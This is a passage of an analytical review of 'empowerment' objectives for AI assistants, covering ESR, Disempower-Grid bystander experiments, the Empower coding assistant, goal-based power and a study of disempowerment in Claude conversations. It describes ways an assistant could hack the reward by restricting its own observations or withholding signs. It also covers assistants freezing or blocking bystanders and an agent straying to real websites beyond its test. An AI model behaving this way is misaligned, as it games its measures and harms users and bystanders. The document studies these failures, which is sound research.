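In their problem setup, Myers and colleagues write that "we do not have separate observations for the human and robot". ESR therefore uses the same state to measure the effects of the human's actions and to represent what the human is presumed to know when choosing them.

A shared state merges two things that Salge and Polani had kept apart: the human's influence on what the human senses and the human's influence on what the robot senses. An assistant can then earn reward by increasing either one. For example, a person locked in a small cell might turn left or right equally often, while an assistant outside walks to the left or right corner to match. The person's action now has one bit of influence on the assistant's position, which counts because that position is part of the shared state, even though the person is still locked in and may not see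 the assistant.

One behaviour in Overcooked is as consistent with this pattern as with helpfulness. The assistant learned to wait until the human put an onion in an empty pot and then add one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. Following the human's lead is often helpful, but it also makes the human's last action more visible in the state.

The second job causes a problem when a real person doesn't know the state. Suppose someone wants to go to the kitchen, which is behind one of two doors. The door changes from day to day, but the assistant's record includes the current one, and lit signs point the person to it. They always take the correct door, so their action is predictable from the state and effective empowerment is zero. If the assistant switches off the signs, the person has to guess. Their guess determines which room they enter, so effective empowerment rises to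 one bit. The measure therefore favors withholding information the person needs.

Myers and colleagues list the shared state as a limitation. They warn that an assistant able to restrict the information in its own observations could engage in reward hacking, which means collecting reward without doing what the designer intended. They don't describe how, but the kitchen example shows one way. Suppose the signs stay on and the assistant turns its camera so that its record no longer shows where the kitchen is. The person still walks straight there, but in the assistant's record they now seem equally likely to choose either door, and that choice determines where they end up. The estimate rises from zero to one bit, though nothing has changed for the person. Channel capacity would be one bit in all three cases, because either door is open to the person throughout.

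An assistant with a movable camera could also exploit capacity by choosing what to watch. If it watches the cabinet with eight arrangements, it records three bits whether or not the person's four doors are locked, so locking them doesn't lower the measured capacity. In both cases the assistant changes the measurement instead of the person's situation. A fixed record of the full state would rule this out, but an assistant with cameras in a house doesn't have one.

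### A theorem that depends on how the designer lists the states

Myers and colleagues also offer a reason to expect effective empowerment to help people get what they want. Let $\mathcal J$ be the average reward a person obtains, over all the goals they might have, and let $\beta$ measure how closely their choices follow expected reward (at $\beta=0$ they choose at random). For $\gamma$ close enough to 1, the theorem is

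$$\sqrt{\mathcal E_\gamma(\pi_H,\pi_R)}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal J^{\gamma}_{\pi_R}(\pi_H).$$

High effective empowerment would then guarantee a certain level of reward. The theorem assumes that every state can be reached. It also assumes that, apart from a shift and a rescaling, people's rewards are equally likely to divide a fixed total weight among the modelled states in any way.

Under this second assumption, the list of states implies a claim about what people prefer. Suppose a world has three states, one for each of three rooms. Each has an average weight of 1/3, and the chance that a person's favourite state is the third room is also 1/3. If the designer installs a sensor that records whether the lamp in the third room is on, that room becomes two states. Each of the four states now has an average weight of 1/4. The third room's share and the chance that it contains the person's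 favourite state both rise to 1/2, even though the person has not changed and may not care about the lamp. A sensor that distinguished eight versions of the third room would raise both figures to 8/10.

The new list can change which of the assistant's actions appears to help the person more. Suppose the person is in the first room and the assistant can open either the second or the third. With three states, each option gives access to the person's favourite state with probability 2/3. With four states, and with the lamp under the person's control, the probability is 1/2 if the assistant opens the second room and 3/4 if it opens the third. Myers and colleagues note that their argument also works for other distributions of reward if one adds a correction for states that people are more likely to want. But the correction requires knowing what people want, which the method was meant to do without.

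Ji and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the 2024 paper, deal with splitting explicitly in their later theorem on empowerment and reward. They give each state a reference weight $b$ and draw its reward from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/b$. In their example, two states with weights of 1/2 are each split into two states with weights of 1/4. The variance of each reward doubles from 2 to 4, but averaging over the two halves of a state halves it again, so the overall distribution of rewards stays the same. If the variance were fixed, splitting would halve the variance of the average.

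This works because every state splits in the same way. If only the third of three states splits, the designer has to divide its old weight of 1/3 into two weights of 1/6. If the designer instead resets all four weights to 1/4, the average reward from the two halves of the third state has variance 2, while the reward from each of the other states has variance 4, even though all three states started equal. Dividing the old weight preserves an earlier judgement about how much each state matters, but someone has to make that judgement first.

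The condition on the horizon weakens the 2024 theorem further. Its proof relies on the later state becoming independent of the current action as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If a move's effects fade within ten steps, about 10% of the sampled later states fall inside that window at $\gamma=0.99$, and about 1% at $\gamma=0.999$. The person's expected reward is an average over those same later states, so it also stops depending on the current action. A person with a fixed $\beta$ then chooses almost at random, and effective empowerment shrinks to zero whatever the assistant does. This makes the guarantee little help in choosing between assistants. The experiments, which used $\gamma=0.9$, are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

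### What a bystander loses

ESR assumes a single human, and Myers and colleagues caution that designers must consider whose empowerment to maximize. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied what happens to a bystander, someone who shares the space but whom the assistant does not serve. They compare the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over an episode, under two assistants:

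$$D_B=J_B(\text{reference assistant})-J_B(\text{trained assistant}).$$

The reference assistant acts at random. If $D_B$ is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. In the definition, the outcome is the joint state, which includes the positions and goals of the user, the bystander and the assistant, and relevant features of the environment.

Their test suite, Disempower-Grid, places all three on a small grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander are programs that plan the shortest path to their goals, and a new goal appears whenever they reach one. Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts of five by five cells for each of four kinds of assistant. They trained each kind both to raise the user's empowerment and to infer and serve the user's goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment:

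| What the assistant can do | Raises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| the same, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The overall range is 27–96%, but only 27–56% for assistants that raise empowerment. The two objectives differed significantly only for the two assistants that could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant that infers goals treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes them. The other assistant computes the user's empowerment as if the bystander moved at random, so it has less reason to do this.

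The rates are hard to interpret without the size of the losses, because the definition counts any positive difference, however small. If the table follows that rule, an assistant that helped bystanders as often as it harmed them would score 50%, and only the 96% rate is far above that. The layouts also make harm more likely. The generator traps the user behind boxes and places the remaining boxes away from the bystander's path, so the assistant has boxes to move and the bystander starts with a clear path that could be blocked.

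The estimator in the appendix records only the cell where each agent ends up, not the full joint state. For each agent, it tries every possible first action, then moves all agents at random for the remaining two steps. Boxes, goals and the other agents matter only if they affect the agent's final cell. The estimator also gives each first action equal probability, whereas the definition uses the agent's actual behaviour over all three steps. On an open grid where an agent can step in four directions or stay put, the estimate is about 0.71 bits, compared with a three-step capacity of $\log_2 25\approx 4.64$ bits over the same cells.

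The estimator also has the assistant move at random, so it captures the situations the trained assistant creates but not how that assistant would respond to the bystander's next move. It would therefore understate the harm from an assistant that stood aside but blocked the bystander whenever they approached.

A loss of control over one's own position is easier to perceive than most losses of control, because people usually know where they are and notice when something stops them. In the layouts that Yang and colleagues examined closely, one assistant parked on the bystander's goal, another narrowed a passage with boxes and stood in it, and a third froze the bystander whenever the user was near. A person would notice all of these. In another layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner and the assistant left the box where it was. The bystander would know they were trapped, but not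 that a randomly acting assistant might have freed them, because they never see the comparison that defines the loss.

Other losses are harder to notice. Yang et al. introduce the problem with a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the manager's colleagues to coordinate. A colleague who hasn't yet tried to book a room has lost an option without perceiving it. Counting the joint state would be better here than counting the colleague's percepts, because an assistant that counted only percepts could take away any control that people had not yet missed. The published estimator wouldn't detect this loss either, since the colleague can still walk to the same places.

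Yang and colleagues also tried training the assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment assistant had harmed the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. Both terms use the same estimator, so the objective protects only the bystander's freedom of movement.

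### Agents that see only part of the state

Disempower-Grid defines separate observations. The user and bystander can see the goals, but an assistant that raises empowerment cannot. This difference affects only how they act, and the estimator doesn't use it. Yang and colleagues name partial observability as a limitation, and Myers and colleagues planned to test ESR where the human's state is only partly observable. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* also leaves partial observability open. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies effective empowerment to writing, with the text as the state.

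No assistant published in these years appears to compute a person's empowerment over that person's partial observations and test the result. The nearest work concerns single agents. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) gives a formula that replaces states with the agent's current and future observations, but its main framework assumes full observation. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) defines empowerment for each pair of a state and a belief about the world, and measures effects in future observations. Each pair is a separate optimization problem, so the computation grows with the number of beliefs as well as states.

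*Active Inference* shows how an agent's beliefs affect its empowerment. Its agent can go left, go right, or visit a cue that reveals where some cheese is. In a simplified version, before the agent has seen the cue, left and right are equally likely to lead to cheese. Its next observation can then reveal only whether it went to the cue or to one of the sides, so its empowerment is one bit. Once it knows where the cheese is, it can predict a different observation for each of the three actions, and its empowerment rises to $\log_2 3\approx 1.58$ bits, even though the cheese and the paths to it have not moved.

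An assistant could give a person the same gain by telling them where something is. If it assumes the person already sees the full state, it calculates no gain in capacity from telling them anything. With effective empowerment, it may even calculate a loss, as with the kitchen signs. To value information correctly, it would need to estimate what the person believes. The single agents don't face this problem, because the beliefs in the formula are their own. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) allows the robot's model of the world to be partially observed and includes people's beliefs about how others will behave, but it measures people's power by the goals they can reach.

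## Text as the measured outcome (2025–2026)

The team that built ESR, joined by Jens Tuyls, next applied effective empowerment to programming. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (October 2025), Evan Ellis, Vivek Myers and colleagues trained a coding assistant that suggests the next stretch of code for the human to accept or reject. The state is the program text written so far. The human and the assistant both see this text, so assuming a shared state seems more reasonable here than in a house full of cameras. But the text also records what the human typed, which changes what the measure can detect.

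### Completing what is predictable

Much of any program is boilerplate, routine code that almost anyone would write the same way. Ellis and colleagues reason that a person typing boilerplate has little empowerment, because their actions are predictable and so carry little information about the future. They conclude that the assistant should write the boilerplate and stop where the human has a real choice to make.

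A language model determines where to stop. Such models process text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and assign a probability to every possible next token. Write $\ell_{1:n}$ for the first $n$ tokens of a program and $\hat\pi$ for the language model's probabilities. The method, called Empower, takes the longest continuation that satisfies

$$-\log_2\hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\,|\,\ell_{1:n})<\eta.$$

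The left side is the surprise of the continuation in bits. Surprise adds up across tokens, so the threshold $\eta$ limits the whole completion, whose probability must stay above $2^{-\eta}$. For each training example, the method cuts a finished piece of code at some point, finds the longest continuation whose surprise stays below $\eta$, and trains the assistant to supply it. This requires no human feedback or reinforcement learning.

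The threshold was 0.32 bits in the main simulations and 4 bits in the study with people. At 0.32 bits, a completion needs a probability above 80%, so the tokens in a 20-token completion must average about 99%. At 4 bits, a probability just above 6% is enough, and the average can fall to 87%. Such a completion could include three choices, each as uncertain as a coin flip. The lay summary of the 2026 conference version describes training on text that the assistant "is confident every human would write", which fits the 0.32-bit threshold much better than the 4-bit one.

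### The outcome drops out of the formula

Ellis and colleagues connect the method to effective empowerment with the horizon set to its shortest value. Write $\ell^H_{n+1}$ for the token the human types next and $\ell^+$ for the text that follows from it. Then

$$I(\ell^H_{n+1};\ell^+\,|\,\ell_{1:n})=H(\ell^H_{n+1}\,|\,\ell_{1:n})-H(\ell^H_{n+1}\,|\,\ell^+,\ell_{1:n})\le H(\ell^H_{n+1}\,|\,\ell_{1:n}).$$

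They use the entropy on the right as an upper bound on empowerment. The bound leaves out the uncertainty about the human's token that remains once one has the later text. But the later text contains that token, so one can simply read it at position $n+1$. No uncertainty remains, the subtracted term is zero, and the bound is exact:

$$I(\ell^H_{n+1};\ell^+\,|\,\ell_{1:n})=H(\ell^H_{n+1}\,|\,\ell_{1:n}).$$

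The right side has no outcome variable, so it measures how unpredictable the human's typing is, regardless of what the typing accomplishes. A longer horizon would not help as long as the token stays where the human put it, which it always did in the simulations because neither party could change earlier code. In an ordinary editor, people delete text, which can bring the mutual information below the entropy, but only because the text no longer records everything they typed.

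This is close to the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an agent that senses its own past actions has the same empowerment everywhere. If the human can type any of 100,000 tokens, the channel capacity over the text is $\log_2 100{,}000\approx16.6$ bits at every point in every program. The measure in Empower varies only because it is computed from the tokens the human is expected to type, instead of the choice of tokens that would maximize capacity.

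Ellis and colleagues take those habits from the assistant's own language model as it was before training, and they score only the one continuation that the program actually contains. Averaged over many continuations, surprise equals the human's entropy plus a penalty for the model's errors, so the average is still an upper bound on that entropy. The surprise of a single continuation can be above or below the entropy.

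They also withhold the programming problem from the scoring model. This is sensible because a programmer who knows what the program must do may have only one reasonable next step, and would otherwise score close to zero. Without the problem, the model is uncertain wherever the code depends on the human's goal, so completions tend to stop there, provided the goal visibly affects what programmers usually write.

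### A variable name and a comparison sign

Suppose a programmer is about to name a variable and is equally likely to call it `count` or `total`. The choice carries one bit. If they use the name consistently, the program behaves in exactly the same way with either one. A few lines later they compare an age with a limit, and the language model gives 99% to `<` and 1% to `<=`. This choice carries

$$-0.99\log_2 0.99-0.01\log_2 0.01\approx0.08\text{ bits},$$

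yet it determines whether the program lets in someone exactly at the limit. The table compares the two choices under both quantities and both outcome variables.

| The human chooses | Effective empowerment over text | Capacity over text | Effective empowerment over behaviour | Capacity over behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| between two names, 50% each | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| between two signs, 99% and 1% | 0.08 bits | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 1 bit |

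If the outcome is the program's behaviour, the choice of sign matters more than the choice of name under both capacity and effective empowerment. If the outcome is the text, the two choices tie under capacity, and the name comes out as about twelve times as important as the sign under effective empowerment. The toggle board in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* outscored the human's goals for a similar reason.

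With a threshold of 0.32, Empower therefore has the human write the name and the assistant write the comparison sign. If a training program contains `<`, the sign adds only 0.014 bits of surprise and the completion can include it, whereas `<=` adds 6.64 bits and the completion has to end before it. But the code before the sign may be identical in both cases, so the assistant learns to continue with `<` nearly every time, even for the one programmer in a hundred who needs `<=`.

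The suggested sign is right 99% of the time, which would be a good defense of this if the possible mistakes were about equally harmful. But a wrong sign can leave an error that nobody notices for months, while a wrong name takes only a few keystrokes to fix. A suggested name would be wrong half the time and the suggested sign only 1% of the time, so the sign does more expected harm if a wrong sign is more than 50 times as harmful as a wrong name. That is plausible for a program that people rely on, but not for every program.

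The programmer can still reject the suggestion, so in principle they keep their full bit of control over the sign, but using it depends on reading what they accept. If they accept four lines at a glance, the sign may never become part of their percept, even though it is in the file and on the screen. Effective empowerment over the text doesn't measure this, because it counts the tokens the human types and not the ones they accept.

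One problem in the study with people contains this kind of trap. Participants had to write Python code that moves a player around a grid and checks whether the player has stepped into lava. The grid's top left square is row 1, column 1, but Python numbers list items from zero. A language model would probably predict `grid[r][c]`, which checks the wrong square here. The correct code subtracts one from both `r` and `c`.

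For programs, unlike a house, a possible remedy is to run both versions on the same inputs and count only differences in their outputs. This would be hard to apply to half-written code, which often won't run. It would also give no value to the names in the code, which may matter a great deal to a colleague who has to maintain the program.

### Programs written by models, for models

Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistant with a language model as the programmer. At each turn, the simulated programmer accepted or rejected a suggestion and then added up to ten tokens of its own. The test set contained 554 competition problems, and an attempt succeeded only if the finished program passed every test. The table gives results with Google's Gemma-3-27B as the programmer. One comparison assistant was an untrained model limited to ten tokens, and the other had learned to supply the next 20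 tokens of a program, predictable or not.

| Assistant model | Measure | Empower | Untrained, 10 tokens | Trained on next 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | problems solved | 17.6% | 6.4% | 7.0% |
| | suggestions accepted | 67.0% | 64.9% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | problems solved | 17.8% | 9.0% | 8.6% |
| | suggestions accepted | 63.0% | 58.2% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | problems solved | 17.0% | 6.2% | 8.8% |
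| | suggestions accepted | 65.9% | 53.0% | 38.1% |

Empower roughly doubled the success rate or did better. The project page reports an average gain of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but the detailed results show a smaller average gain over the 20-token baseline across the three assistant models, about 117% with Gemma as the programmer and 98% with a larger Llama model. The abstract of the conference version omits the 192% figure.

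These results count against the worry about predictable decisions. If the assistant had often inserted a wrong but ordinary-looking choice into the program, fewer programs should have passed. But the simulated programmer had instructions to check each suggestion for bugs before accepting it, which a busy person may not do.

The simulated programmer was also unusually easy to predict. The training data consisted of attempted solutions to 4,138 problems from a programming competition site. For each simulated programmer, the team generated the solutions with the same language model that later played the part, and did not check them for correctness. The assistant therefore learned which stretches were predictable by studying the writing of the programmer it would later help. According to the conference abstract, the method needs only examples of "human-written text", and it could use such text,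 but in these experiments the text came from models.

A further measure, the discounted pass rate, multiplies each success by

$$0.999^{\,0.1\times\text{tokens read}\;+\;0.5\times\text{tokens written}},$$

so that a solution is worth less if it took the human more work. Suppose a correct program is 300 tokens long. If the human writes all of it, the score is about 0.86. If the assistant writes all of it and the human only reads it, the score is about 0.97. Empower did best on this measure too, but the measure rewards saving the human effort, and an assistant that made every decision correctly would score higher still. It can't show that the assistant leaves important decisions to the human.

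Acceptance rate is no better a guide. With the larger Llama model as the programmer and Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, the untrained ten-token version had more of its suggestions accepted than Empower (53.7% vs. 31.7%) but solved fewer problems (15.6% vs. 28.2%).

### What 18 programmers preferred

In the study with people, each of the 18 participants worked on one of two Python problems, the lava grid or a keyboard with unusual special keys. They worked alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant was which. Both assistants were versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one trained with Empower using the 4-bit threshold and the other untrained and limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Ellis and colleagues chose this pair because participants in a pilot study had tended to prefer them.

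| | Empower | Untrained, 20 tokens | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| would enjoy using more | 78% | 22% | 0.015 |
| more relevant suggestions | 61% | 39% | 0.240 |
| suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% | 0.0002 |
| characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 | 0.0118 |
| suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 | |
| characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 | |

The 78% is 14 of 18 people. The p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.031, so the preference is reasonably secure for such a small group. Seventeen of the 18 also said they had to delete less of Empower's work.

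The last two rows of the table help explain the other rows. Multiplying suggestions by acceptance rates gives about 17 accepted suggestions per person with Empower and 21 with the other assistant. Empower's acceptance rate was therefore higher because people rejected fewer of its suggestions, even though they also accepted fewer. The difference in deletions also reflects the length of the suggestions. If accepted suggestions were as long as the average one, people deleted about 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and 16% from the other assistant.

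People may simply have liked being interrupted less often and by shorter suggestions. Ellis and colleagues attribute the preference to the empowerment objective, which trains the assistant to stop where the human becomes hard to predict. They may be right, but separating the two explanations would have required a third assistant that made equally few and equally short suggestions, placed without regard to predictability. The simulations included an assistant with a tighter length limit, but the study with people did not.

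None of these figures measures the participants' control over their programs. Accepting a suggestion shows that someone was willing to keep it for the moment, and deleting it shows that they later found something wrong with it. A suggestion containing an error they never noticed would be accepted and never deleted, so it would count as a success. The results also don't include how many participants ended up with a working program. A more direct test would give participants slightly different requirements, such as including or excluding people exactly at an age limit, and check whether each finished program met the requirement its author was given. This would measure whether differences in what people wanted changed what their programs did.

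### When different words describe the same state

A computer can compare two versions of a program's text exactly. Ordinary language is harder to compare, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" are different strings for the same state. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, by Jinyeop Song, Jeff Gore and Max Kleiman-Weiner, offers a way to handle this. They measure the effective empowerment of the language model agent itself, a program that acts by producing text, and not that of a person it helps. They note that the original definition used sensory observations, but they define the outcome as the hidden state behind the text to capture the agent's "true influence".

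Their method turns each observation into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. It then compares how well the current text predicts later text with and without the agent's action, much as ESR does with states. In two small games, a grid and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the estimates closely tracked directly computed values, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. When Song and colleagues randomly reworded the grid descriptions, counting distinct strings gave a root-mean-square error of 0.302 bits, compared with 0.048 for the embedding method.

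An embedding groups texts without sharp boundaries, and its training determines which differences it preserves. Merging paraphrases is desirable in the grid, but with code the same tendency might merge two versions of a program that differ only in `<` and `<=`, since their text is almost identical.

Keeping too many differences inflated some scores in the larger tests. On a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop, smaller, less capable models invented invalid commands and received a variety of error messages. The method counted this variety as influence, so these models scored higher than the more capable one. On a web-browsing benchmark, one model left the test site for real websites in 40% of its attempts at forum tasks. It failed most of the tasks but scored well on empowerment because it reached many different pages. An assistant that measured a human's empowerment this way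 could score well by giving the human many ways to produce error messages.

The method picked out some actions that clearly matter. In a test where agents had to find a password before they could use a shop's administration pages, the estimate averaged 0.268 bits when agents entered valid login details and −0.094 bits when they entered invalid ones. The estimate can be negative, although true mutual information can't. Song and colleagues suggest using such jumps to detect when an agent gains access to more than its designers intended.

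### Rating conversations from outside

A person's control over what they say to a partner or decide about their health is harder to measure from later text than their control over a program. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. They consider someone "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values.

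This concept differs from channel capacity. A prisoner with almost no options can be empowered in this sense if they understand their situation and act on their values. Someone who chooses among a hundred options based on a delusion is disempowered, although their capacity may be high. The definition also doesn't include bits, a horizon or a comparison with what the person could have done instead.

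It does refer directly to what the person values, but a transcript seldom reveals this, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rate the potential for disempowerment. A smaller language model first discards irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rates this potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe in each of three categories. A severe case might be an assistant confirming a user's claim about a government plot (distorted beliefs), a user saying they trust only the assistant's ethical guidance (value judgments), or a user handing over decisions in many parts of life (actions).

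On a set of conversations that people also rated, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level on everything except severe cases. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the results as precise estimates.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential was rarer in the other two categories, but still exceeded one in 10,000 conversations in each. Moderate or severe potential in any category was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. It was below 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of use. By this measure, programming is among the areas where an assistant is least likely to displace a person's judgement, so Empower's results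 there may be weak evidence about help with personal matters.

Signs that the potential had become real were less frequent. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their values in 0.018%. Some of the latter had sent messages that the assistant wrote for them, then came back to express regret, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, because people who regret something may not return to tell the assistant.

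They compared the ratings with users' approval in a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average in all three categories. Approval was also above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where they had acted against their values or made judgments that weren't their own, which the raters often recognised by expressions of regret.

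This pattern would be expected if people can report only the losses they notice. Someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory has no reason to give the conversation a low rating, but someone whose message ended a friendship does. Users might also approve because they wanted to hand over a decision and were content with the result, in which case the outside rating leaves out something that matters. The user ratings cover whole conversations and come only from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

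The raters' categories are a choice of variables, just as a robot's position sensor is. The categories are closer to what people care about, but a language model applies them to a transcript without access to the user's values or to what happened after the conversation. Approval comes from the user, but users give it early and can't account for what they haven't noticed. The 18 programmers gave their preferences under similar conditions, after 15 minutes with each assistant.

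## Sets of possible goals in place of sensors (2025–2026)

The study of Claude conversations had to rate people's situations without knowing what they valued. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose an assistant that does not need this knowledge. For each item on a list of things a person might want, it works out how likely the person would be to get it if they wanted it. It then combines these probabilities into a figure called goal-based power, measured in bits. The list of goals replaces the outcome variable, and the formula contains no channel or sensor.

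Heitzig and Potham object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals, which they see as a key part of power. They are inspired by the economist Amartya Sen, whose capability approach judges people's welfare by what they are able to do and be.

### From a list of goals to a number of bits

A goal $g$ is a set of world states, those in which the person has what they wanted. "Being at the office" is the set of all states in which the person is there, whatever the weather. The attainment probability of $g$ from state $s$ is

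$$C_g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g,\\ 0 & \text{if everything ends at } s \text{, outside } g,\\ \gamma\,\mathbb E[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The average assumes that the person acts as someone who wanted $g$ would act. The assistant's behaviour is the same for every goal, because it doesn't know which one the person has. The discount $\gamma$ makes slow routes count for less. Setting it to 1, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* does in its examples, makes $C_g$ simply the probability of reaching the goal.

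Individual power adds up the goals on the list:

$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta},\qquad \zeta>1.$$

Someone who can reach any of $k$ goals with certainty has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. The exponent $\zeta$ gives more weight to goals the person can reach reliably. Suppose a building has two lifts, and each stops at random at one of two floors. The lifts serve different floors. A person who wants a particular floor reaches it half the time, so at $\zeta=2$ the sum is $4\times\frac14=1$ and power is zero bits. If each lift went to one fixed floor, the sum would be 2 and power would be one bit. Channel capacity is one bit in both cases, because the floor always shows which lift the person took.

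Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for $I$ from axioms, conditions they think a measure of power should meet. Power should depend on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are, and it should rise when any goal becomes easier to attain. Adding an unreachable goal should not change it, and a goal that is equally attainable in two situations should not affect which of them ranks higher. Together with continuity, these conditions require a sum with one term per goal. A preference for reliability makes the terms curve upwards. If discounting every goal equally must leave the ranking unchanged, each term has to be a power of $C_g$. The logarithm follows from requiring the power of two unrelated situations to add up.

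The axioms for $C_g$ are less decisive, because they allow a family of formulas. Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest one and call this a pragmatic choice.

Heitzig and Potham published the same formula for individual power in 2025, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. That paper used fixed equations for how people decide, while the new one lets the designer provide any model of human behaviour. The new paper also contains most of the proofs. In both, the assistant combines the power figures for different people, giving the most weight to those with the least power.

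### Ten buttons without labels

Suppose a person can press only one of ten buttons, and each button opens the way to a different room. The list of goals consists of the ten rooms.

| | Channel capacity | Goal-based power, $\zeta=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| correct labels | 3.32 bits | $\log_2(10\times1^2)\approx3.32$ bits |
| no labels | 3.32 bits | $\log_2(10\times0.1^2)\approx-3.32$ bits |
| labels that are all wrong | 3.32 bits | $\log_2 0=-\infty$ |

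The wiring is the same in each row, so the capacity is too. Without labels, the person guesses and finds the right room one time in ten. If they trust labels that are all wrong, they never find it. *Goal Revelation* proves a related result about the mutual information between a person's goal and the course of events. Rewiring an interface so that every goal leads to the wrong outcome leaves this quantity unchanged, even though the person can no longer reach any goal.

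Klyubin and colleagues' "subjective" variant of capacity accounts for missing labels because it starts from what the person knows. It is zero if the person thinks every wiring equally likely, but it would still be 3.32 bits for someone who trusts the wrong labels.

Missing labels affect goal-based power only through the model of behaviour, which gives the probability of each action for each combination of world state and goal. The labels are part of the state, and the designer has to specify that people press the right button when they can read the labels and a random one when they can't. In the 2025 paper, this difference followed from the equations, under which people prepare for the worst action the assistant has not ruled out, so unlabelled buttons all look equally bad. Under the 2026 approach, a designer who assumed that people always know the wiring would get 3.32 bits with or without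 labels.

A drawback of the exponent is that an assistant that couldn't label the buttons would rather choose the room itself than let the person guess. If it ignores the buttons and takes everyone to room 7, one goal has probability 1 and the others 0, so power is zero bits, which is higher than the −3.32 bits for guessing. Yet a person equally likely to want any of the rooms gets the right one 10% of the time either way. In a two-button version, Heitzig and Potham likewise found that doing one of two tasks unasked scores higher than offering unlabelled buttons, and that labelled buttons score higher still if people are rational enough to use them.

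The figure is negative partly because the list of goals leaves out the starting position. One of Heitzig and Potham's axioms requires every state to belong to some goal, so the person has always attained at least one goal and power cannot fall below zero. If "stay here" is added to the list, the labelled buttons give $\log_2 11\approx3.46$ bits and the unlabelled ones give $\log_2 1.1\approx0.14$ bits.

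Heitzig and Potham use a symmetry argument to justify the exponent $\zeta=2$. If chance alone picks among $k$ outcomes, they argue, power should be as far below zero as it is above zero when the person picks, and only $\zeta=2$ gives this value, $-\log_2 k$. But the axiom that rules out negative power, which they describe as crucial for deriving the formula, removes this symmetry. The axioms support an exponent above 1, and the choice of 2 is a convention.

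### Proved results and expected behaviour

Capacity always rises with the number of distinguishable options. Heitzig and Potham prove that an assistant maximizing goal-based power would stop adding them at some point. Their model assumes that a person choosing from a menu of $k$ items, each of which fulfils a different goal, picks the one they want with probability

$$C=\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+k-1},$$

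where $\beta$ measures how accurately they choose. Power is then highest at $k\approx(e^\beta-1)/(\zeta-1)$. With $\beta=3$, a person choosing between two items picks the wrong one about 5% of the time. At $\zeta=2$, this gives:

| Items on the menu | Capacity | Chance of picking the wanted item | Goal-based power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.32 bits | 83% | 1.80 bits |
| 19 | 4.25 bits | 53% | 2.40 bits |
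| 100 | 6.64 bits | 17% | 1.51 bits |

Heitzig and Potham conclude that the assistant will not overwhelm people with options. But at $\beta=3$ the best menu has 19 items, and people choosing from it get something other than what they wanted almost half the time. For any accurate chooser, the success rate at the best length is close to $(\zeta-1)/\zeta$, which is one half at $\zeta=2$. The best length depends heavily on $\beta$, for which the 2025 paper suggests values between 3 and 7. At 7, the best menu has about 1,100 items.

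Three other proofs concern equally small models. In the first, the assistant decides how many times a person must give an order before it obeys. If the person errs 10% of the time and discounts each step by 1%, the assistant requires the order twice. With the same figures, the 2025 version required it three times, because it did not discount the final, successful round. The second proof shows that an assistant does at least as well by committing in advance to what it would do anyway, if it serves one perfectly rational person and always takes the best action.

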